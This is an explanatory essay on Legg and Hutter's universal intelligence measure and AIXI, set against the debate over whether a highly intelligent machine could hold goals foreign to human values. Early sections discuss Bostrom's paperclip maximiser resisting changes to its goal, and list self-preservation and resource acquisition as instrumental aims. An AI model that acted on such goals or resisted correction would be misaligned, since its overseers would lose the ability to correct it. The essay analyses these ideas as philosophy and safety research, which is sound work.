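# Universal intelligence and whether a general intelligence could have values wholly foreign to human ones

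## The question and the terms it needs

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of intelligence for any system that perceives and acts, including people, flies and robots. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit machines with senses, bodies and surroundings quite unlike ours. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they built the measure from one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This sentence leaves open which goals the agent has, so it bears on an old philosophical dispute about whether a mind that reasons very well must also come to want sensible things.

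The usual modern example of an intelligence with values foreign to human ones is a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He wrote that it might have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible, and might resist any attempt to change that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. These examples matter even if nobody expects such machines, because if a highly intelligent machine could have goals this empty, it is hard to see which goals it could not have.

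To say that a machine "cares about" paperclips means here that its choices steer towards more of them. It implies nothing about feelings.

### The Two Coins Game

An *agent* is anything that receives perceptions and chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, based on everything that has happened so far.

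Legg and Hutter illustrate these terms with a simple game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar. A wrong guess wins nothing, and another round begins. The player is the agent. The environment is the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 0 or 1.

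A player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show. The coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head, so a player who always guesses one wins half the rounds. A player who picks zero, one or two at random wins a third of them, because one of the three guesses is right however the coins land. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds (0.8 × 0.8), and always guessing one wins only 32 per cent.

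| Policy | Wins with fair coins | Wins with biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess none | 25% | 4% |
| Always guess one | 50% | 32% |
| Always guess two | 25% | 64% |
| Guess at random | 33% | 33% |

The best policy for fair coins does slightly worse than blind guessing once the coins have this bias. A better player would start by guessing one head, keep count of the heads, and switch to guessing two when the count made a bias likely. Two becomes the better guess when each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent would adapt in this way, so their definition requires success across many environments rather than in one.

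They write the policy as π and the environment as μ. Given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions, π assigns probabilities to the agent's next action, and μ assigns them to the next observation and reward. For example, "always guess one" is the policy that gives the guess "one" a probability of 1 whatever the history. These definitions don't depend on what kind of thing the agent is, so it can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

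Legg and Hutter chose reward as the way to convey a goal because the alternatives were too narrow. A designer could build a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words works badly even with a dog or a cat. Animal trainers instead reward the right behaviour with treats. In a narrow sense the dog only ever pursues treats, but the trainer can set it almost any task by choosing which behaviour to reward.

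### Utility functions and goals

An agent's wants are distinct from the reward it receives. A *utility function* describes those wants by ranking outcomes or whole histories according to how much the agent prefers them. For example, a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with an umbrella, and 0 to a soaking. On the standard theory of rational choice, which Müller and Cannon (2021) summarise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 7 and carrying it scores 8, so she carries it. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, leaving it scores 9, so she leaves it.

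The new forecast changed what she did but not any of her three numbers. Someone who loved getting wet could read the same forecast just as well and go out without an umbrella in both cases.

Utility and reward can differ. An uncle who plays the Two Coins Game for his niece's pocket money might hope that she keeps it. If he guesses "none" every time, he wins only a quarter of the rounds, which is the best result for his goal that fair coins allow. He would still rank as a poor player on a score that counts dollars.

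Goals also differ in why the agent has them. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. People who look forward to an evening with old friends mostly want the evening for its own sake. Bostrom's everyday example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want, and they would no longer want to file if the government abolished income tax.

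Agents with very different final goals often share instrumental ones. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources as aims that serve almost any end. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might earn money, maintain its equipment and study metallurgy, and someone who saw only these activities could hardly tell it from a human manufacturer. Any strangeness would lie in the purpose the activities served, so "foreign values" here means final goals that humans do not share. This definition can be read in weaker and stronger senses.

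### Hume and the older view

The idea that intelligence can serve any goal owes most to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. By "passions" he meant all desires and emotions, including calm ones.

According to Hume, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers what causes what. Neither is enough to make anybody act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle his debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, or about anything else the sum might affect, the answer would not move him. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another cannot move us if we are indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason cannot prevent an action either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse.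 He thought that when people describe a struggle between reason and passion, they are feeling a struggle between passions, and they mistake the calmer one for reason because it causes so little disturbance. His examples of calm passions include benevolence and kindness to children.

Hume's second argument bears more directly on the paperclip machine. A desire cannot be false, he argued, because it does not represent the world as a belief does. It is just a state that someone is in, like thirst, so we cannot use reason to correct it. Hume allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, and when we choose means that will not achieve our end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, for example, stops longing for it once he learns that it is not. Where neither kind of mistake is present, we cannot use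 reason to justify or condemn the desire. Hume accepted that even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not, in itself, contrary to reason.

If paperclips replace the finger in Hume's example, the result is close to Bostrom's machine. Bostrom cites Hume's theory in support of his claim but denies that the claim depends on it.

Hume acknowledged that he was opposing most moral philosophy, ancient and modern, which he said rested on the belief that a rational creature must govern its conduct by reason and subdue any motive that resists. On this view, wanting the right things is part of reasoning well. G. J. Mattey, in a commentary on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces the view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

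Aristotle's version, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, separates two abilities that the word "intelligence" can refer to. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A bad man can be very clever, calculating correctly and getting exactly what he wanted, even though it does him great harm. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true view of what is worth pursuing. Aristotle held that wickedness distorts that view, and he concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

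Aristotle thought that good aims come from virtue, which is a matter of character, rather than from calculation alone, and that practical wisdom finds the means to achieve them. He also observed that what is good and what counts as practically wise are different for humans and for fish. An Aristotelian could therefore accept that a very different creature would be wise to pursue very different things, though it is harder to see how paperclips could be the good of any creature.

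Immanuel Kant's practical philosophy was largely a response to the subordinate role that Hume and other British empiricists gave to reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's account of reason* (2009). Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the rule "take the means to your ends" binds an agent only if there are also norms about which ends to adopt. If she is right, Hume's followers cannot accept norms about means while rejecting norms about ends. But her claim is about what agents ought to do, and a machine could make paperclips efficiently whether or not any norm required it to.

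The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* still presents it as an open question whether the norms of practical reasoning let us criticise our ends or only our choice of means. The modern dispute about intelligent machines grew out of these two traditions, and much of it repeats their arguments.

### What counts as intelligence

How we define intelligence partly settles whether a general intelligence could have values wholly foreign to ours. Legg and Hutter drew their definition from ten others, most of them by psychologists, which share the idea of an individual who succeeds at something in dealing with the world. The individual's goal may vary. One of the ten, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Bostrom likewise uses the word to mean skill at prediction,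 planning and means-ends reasoning. If intelligence is only this kind of skill, foreign values seem possible, because having the skill doesn't determine which goals it is used for. Bostrom calls the resulting claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question the starting point in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could equally count as a form of intelligence. An agent with that ability could judge an assigned goal worthless and refuse to pursue it. Müller and Cannon make a similar argument. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence of the human sort. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and even someone raised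 to live for counting sand could decide that it wasn't worthwhile. An intellect that exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) replies that reflection needs a standard. When a paperclip machine considers whether it would be better to devote itself to preserving ecosystems, it can only judge "better" by its current goal, and keeping that goal will nearly always produce more paperclips. Häggström doubts that any part of intelligence serves no goal, which is Hume's position applied to machines.

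*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends the opposite view. It dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, on the ground that perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with the needs of living things. In its account, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a plausible account of how animals became intelligent, but it would take a further argument to show that every intelligent agent, including one without that history, must have similar values.

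A richer definition of intelligence does not by itself make the paperclip machine impossible. If intelligence includes good judgement about goals, the machine is not fully intelligent, but it may still plan better than anyone who is. Bostrom similarly warns that a system can fail a demanding standard of rationality and remain very powerful. Ruling the machine out requires a claim about how minds work, namely that no agent could become so capable at everything else without also coming to judge goals well and acting on that judgement. Both parts of that claim are open to challenge. Bostrom granted in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he still left it to the designers to choose its goals.

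Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, Υ, adds up the reward an agent can expect to collect across environments. It has no term for whether the rewarded behavior is worthwhile.

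## The Legg–Hutter definition of universal intelligence

*A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) presents an early version of their one-sentence definition in two pages. The 2007 paper explains at length where the definition came from and how to express it mathematically.

### From expert opinions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter drew their definition from ten earlier ones. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described intelligence as judgement, or the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn called it the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. The earlier definitions share the idea of an individual succeeding at something in the world, which became the agent, the goal and the environment in Legg and Hutter's definition. The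 phrase "wide range" comes from the emphasis on learning and novelty, which implies that the individual does not know the environment beforehand and must cope with many possible ones.

Other experts define intelligence by listing abilities. A statement signed by 52 of them includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter accept that people need these abilities to succeed, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones produce it, so a system that succeeded using abilities no human has would still count as intelligent.

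The experts also disagree about whether to judge intelligence by present ability or by the capacity to gain new abilities over time. H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", which makes a young child look very intelligent, even though an adult can do far more today. Legg and Hutter point out that someone who solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, while someone who solves it eventually may only have tried every possibility. They settle on intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

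### A measure not built around people

Ordinary intelligence tests would not work for machines. An IQ score compares a person with a group of people, and a comparison group of machines would change with every advance in technology. Some questions are also pointless for a computer, which can easily remember digits and do arithmetic. A program with separate routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ and be useless for anything else.

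Researchers studying animals had already run into this problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than with their other senses, so an experimenter who tests them by sight may underrate their intelligence. Judging every species by how many offspring it leaves would avoid that bias, but by that measure bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

The best-known test for machines is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person. If the judges can't tell which is which, the machine passes. Legg and Hutter object that this tests how human a machine seems. To pass, it would have to do arithmetic badly and make typing mistakes on purpose. The verdict also depends on who is judging. One judge took a human for a machine because no human being, the judge thought, would know so much about Shakespeare. And because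 a machine either passes or fails, the test gives little guidance to researchers whose machines are nowhere near passing. A continuous score is more informative about gradual progress, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) claims this advantage for universal intelligence.

### The formula term by term

The first task is to turn a long run of rewards into a single number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning only 0.2 in each, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and then stays ahead. Which agent did better depends on how much weight we give to later rewards.

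The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They chose instead to admit only environments in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own timetable, and may pay out early or late. The *value* of agent π in environment μ is the total reward it can expect there:

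V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on.

Legg and Hutter use "a wide range of environments" to mean every computable environment, which is one where some program can calculate the probability of each possible observation and reward. Such an environment can involve chance. No program can predict a long series of real coin tosses, for example, but a short one can give heads and tails a probability of one half each. They add that no law in standard physics, including quantum theory, breaks this condition. Their class of environments, which they call E, is infinite. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives a proof that no single environment could replace E, at least for agents that never act at random.

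The environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) make the same point in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* by noting that no uniform probability distribution exists on the whole numbers. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The complexity of an environment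 is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. These lengths depend somewhat on the *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs.

An environment of complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. This is the chance of spelling out the shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit. Universal intelligence multiplies the agent's value in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results:

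Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of a longer one. The weights therefore sum to at most 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example of how the sum works, only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A specialist scores perfectly in the most complex environment and zero in the other two, while a generalist does well in the two simpler ones and poorly in the most complex.

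| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.004** | **about 0.135** |

The generalist's score is about 35 times the specialist's. It would lose less than one per cent of its score if it earned nothing in the 8-bit environment.

### Why complexity and not difficulty

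The definition favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5, so the four numbers don't rule out 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Similarly, an agent that favours simple explanations will be right in the environments that carry most weight in Υ.

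An intelligent agent won't choose correctly in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and anyone who says no loses it. After twelve rounds, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The formula allows for this by averaging over environments and giving less weight to those that take a longer program to describe. The game with a shooting in round thirteen takes a longer program than the game without one, so it counts for less.

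Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They argue that the weights must depend on the complexity of the environment to reward agents for using Occam's razor, because an agent using the razor compares explanations of how the whole environment works, and not just solutions that would earn reward. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, which many people would expect a test of intelligence to weight most heavily. An environment could have many intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex.

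*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the formula for giving very high weight to the simplest problems and for using this weighting instead of a real measure of difficulty. With the invented figures above, an agent that could do nothing except master the 3-bit environment would score 0.125, almost as much as the generalist. If the sum included all computable environments, such an agent would miss more of the possible score, but very simple environments would still weigh heavily.

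The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the use of Occam's razor. They find the notion of simplicity vague, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity precise once we choose a reference machine, but the second objection is harder to answer. Since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero as the programs get longer, whatever one believes about nature. But the weight need not halve with every bit, and a 5-bit environment need not count for more than an 8-bit one. Choosing a formula with these properties is a decision about which kind of success to call intelligent.

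### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula would rank some simple agents in a sensible order, reasoning about the scores without calculating them.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It collects some reward, because some environments reward any action, but it misses every pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. It excels at chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

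A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the best rewards so far, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some pattern that such a table can capture.

The basic learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from what it did last time. The best policy is to alternate, but the agent can't learn this because its table does not record its previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn it, and ranks higher.

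Both learners fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent then slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle k gives 2^(−k). An agent that rests in the first two cycles earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while one that climbs and then slides earns 1/4, more than five times as much. Both learners choose the largest immediate reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. An agent that adds its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and it ranks highest of the five.

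The order matches common sense, though the argument for it is loose in places. A bigger table takes longer to fill, so an agent with more memory may learn some simple environments more slowly, and delay loses much of the reward when rewards shrink as fast as they do on the slide. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher. They don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as high.

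### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter introduced *AIXI*, the best possible agent, in 2000, before he and Legg defined the score Υ. AIXI combines a method of prediction with a method of planning. The formula for Υ grew out of a way of ranking agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI.

The prediction method is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It starts with every program that could be producing the data and gives each one a weight that halves with every bit of its length. As data arrive, it discards the programs that predicted something else and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Suppose the program for "add two each time" took 10 bits and the program for the longer formula took 40. After 2, 4, 6, 8 both would survive, but the shorter one would have about a billion times the weight (2³⁰), so the method would predict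 10 with near certainty. If the next number turned out to be 58, it would discard the shorter program and rely on those that remained.

AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to what it does. It keeps every computable environment in play, weighted by simplicity and by how well each has predicted the history so far. For each action open to it, it works out the best plan that starts with that action, averaging the future reward over all the environments by weight. It takes the action with the best plan, observes the result, adjusts the weights and starts again. In symbols, after a history h it chooses

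the action a that maximises: max over π of Σ w(μ | h) · V(π, μ | h, a)

where V(π, μ | h, a) is the reward the agent can still expect in environment μ if it takes action a and then follows policy π. The weight w(μ | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) multiplied by the probability that μ gave to the observations and rewards in h.

This rule explains why no agent can score higher than AIXI. Before anything has happened there is no history, so the weights are 2^(−K(μ)) and the sum that AIXI maximises is Υ. The proof requires AIXI and the score to use the same reference machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states.

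*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, stresses that AIXI earns the highest average reward but not the highest reward in every environment. AIXI would lose to a chess program while still learning the rules, and it would presumably say yes to the man with the gun. It also explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring loses, so it can stop too early. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews later results showing that with a badly chosen universal prior it may never do so.

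Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every object. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces an object, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. We may find shorter and shorter programs for an environment, but we can't always know whether we have found the shortest. Even if K were computable, AIXI's calculations over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

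Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run a limited set of tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a reasonable defence of Υ as a definition, but it doesn't help determine a particular machine's score.

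Schaul and colleagues mention an approximation to AIXI that learned to play noughts and crosses and Pac-Man reasonably well. According to Genewein and colleagues, some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. They also point out that AIXI is uncomputable and so is not among the computable environments it considers, which means it cannot represent itself as part of the world or allow for another AIXI there. Recent work has extended the theory to cover both cases.

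### Three objections

Critics had long attacked tests that look only at behaviour, and Legg and Hutter answer three objections that threaten their own measure.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would appear intelligent but only retrieve stored answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent succeeds. If a table produced success across a huge range of environments, the machine would have an amazing ability to solve problems, and they set out to measure that ability.

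The objection applies fully to Υ. The rewards in each environment have a finite total, and so do the weights, so everything beyond some finite number of cycles and environments adds a negligible amount to the score. A finite table could therefore come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, though it would have to be absurdly large. With ten possible perceptions in each cycle, a table covering 80 cycles would need about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine therefore poses no practical problem for the definition, but his point was about what the word "intelligence" means, and Legg and Hutter disagree with him about that.

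The same disagreement extends to efficiency. Schaul and colleagues consider it a major limitation that two agents with identical behaviour get the same score even if one needs vastly more computation. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about how we use the word "intelligent", but an agent that took a century over each move would have no practical use.

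John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar worry about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, so to people outside he seems to understand the language. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it makes a measurable difference to performance. Υ already measures any such difference in part, because the sum covers performance in every well-defined situation, and understanding that makes no difference has no bearing on how powerful the machine is. This reply does not refute Searle's argument, since he claimed only that performance does not prove understanding. A high Υ is therefore no evidence that an agent understands anything in Searle's sense, including what its rewards are for.

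The third objection comes from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Bruce Edmonds, among others, concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because Υ does not weight every problem equally.

Suppose a sequence of binary digits begins with a thousand zeros. Only two sequences of 1,001 digits begin this way, one ending in a zero and the other in a one. If both are equally likely, no method of prediction can beat a coin toss. The Legg–Hutter weights make the sequence that continues with zeros much more likely, because its program is shorter, so an agent that expects another zero has an advantage. The reply is therefore correct, but it makes the advantage of intelligence depend entirely on the weights. Anyone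 who shares Dominitz and Manski's doubts about simplicity can accept the mathematics and still ask why agents that do well under this weighting deserve to be called intelligent. Legg and Hutter also allow that someone might prove a different theorem that limits the scores of all computable agents, though they knew of none.

### Chollet's alternative

The AI researcher François Chollet proposes a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because he thinks that skill, even across many tasks, is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that developers can give a machine skill by building knowledge into it or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one. With enough data it could master the game, yet it would barely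 be able to generalise. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which was trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but when the public got access to it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to become good at unfamiliar tasks within a given range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that a fair comparison between a machine and a person therefore has to state what each knew at the start, including the basic knowledge people are born with.

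The two definitions overlap more than this suggests. Fast learners also score higher on Υ, because an agent misses out on reward while it is still learning. But an agent that never had to learn because its designers built in the answer scores at least as high. Chollet attributes the intelligence in that case to the designers.

More recent evidence gives Chollet's proposal some support. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys systems that attempt the ARC puzzles, a benchmark he designed to test his idea. Systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which accuracy scores alone would not show. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark made of one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

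Chollet also denies that "universal intelligence" makes sense as a goal for AI research. He compares human intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes, which human bodies did not evolve to do, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He concludes that researchers should first say which range of tasks they care about, and that this choice is subjective.

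Genewein and colleagues partly accept this position. They say they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally, and allow that one could restrict it to tasks of current or future human interest. AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit, so they also suggest a softer version that only makes such tasks more probable. Either version would build human interests into the measure, which Legg and Hutter tried to avoid in 2007.

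Such a change would affect which tasks count but would not require the agent to want what people want. Chollet's definition does not require this either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes it as independent of whether a system sets its own goals, so a machine could learn new skills very efficiently and use all of them to make paperclips.

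## How the score depends on the choice of reference machine

A program that takes ten symbols in one programming language may take a hundred in another, so the complexity of an environment depends on the computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. This machine must be chosen before universal intelligence can be calculated. The choice hardly matters for many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but it can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

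### The invariance theorem

One universal computer can run programs written for another if it has an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Suppose the shortest program for some object takes 500 bits on machine U, and an interpreter for U takes 100 bits on machine U′. Then U′ can produce the object from 600 bits, the interpreter followed by the program. There may be a shorter program for it on U′, but the shortest can't be longer than 600 bits. The same reasoning works in the other direction with another interpreter. The *invariance theorem* states the result for every object x:

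|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter. It depends on the two machines but not on x.

This constant does little harm to prediction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of binary digits that a program generates, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine raises that limit by a constant. A predictor with an unsuitable machine may make more mistakes early on, but it keeps correcting itself as it sees more digits.

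In universal intelligence, an environment's weight falls exponentially with its complexity. If two reference machines differ by c bits in the complexity they assign to an environment, its weight can therefore differ by a factor of 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Much smaller differences can change how agents rank. In the earlier example of the specialist and the generalist, a second machine might make the specialist's environment the simplest of the three.

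| | Specialist's value | Generalist's value | Bits on machine U | Bits on machine U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Environment B | 0 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Environment C | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| **Specialist's Υ** | | | **about 0.004** | **0.125** |
| **Generalist's Υ** | | | **about 0.135** | **about 0.050** |

The machines never disagree by more than five bits, yet they put the agents in opposite orders.

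Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested limiting the choice to simple machines, for example by restricting the number of states and symbols. They expected, but did not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and that their ranking of simple agents would hold under any natural choice of machine.

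### Universal priors that mislead AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how much damage a bad choice of reference machine can do. They define a universal prior as any assignment of positive weights to all computable environments that sums to at most 1. The standard weights qualify on any reference machine, but so do many others. For example, shrinking all the weights in a universal prior and giving the freed weight to any single environment produces another universal prior.

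The symbol ξ stands for the weighted average of all environments under an ordinary universal prior, and ξ′ for the average under an altered one. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less, so the value of a policy also lies between 0 and 1.

The *indifference prior* makes AIXI indifferent to its own actions. In the simplest case, an agent lives for m steps and chooses between two actions at each step. Leike and Hutter alter the reference machine so that every program begins with a key of m binary digits. If the digit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the rest of the program responds. All keys are equally long and so have equal weight, so the chance of a swap at each step is one half, regardless of any earlier swaps. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

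This machine is contrived. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and if the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions matter again.

The *dogmatic prior* does not need a limited lifetime. It starts from any computable policy π, however foolish. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it zero reward and goes on giving it zero for ever, an outcome they call hell. The altered prior mixes ν with ξ:

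ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has a weight of 0.005. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.

Suppose AIXI uses this prior and has followed π so far. Because ν and ξ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, ν is still 100 times as probable as ξ. The probabilities are 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.9901, for ν and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, for ξ.

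If AIXI now deviates from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so deviating is worth at most about 0.0099. If it continues to follow π, ν and ξ give the same predictions, so following π has the same value as it does under ξ. AIXI therefore follows π whenever π is worth more than 0.01. A single positive reward after a deviation would prove that ν was wrong, but AIXI never deviates and so never receives one.

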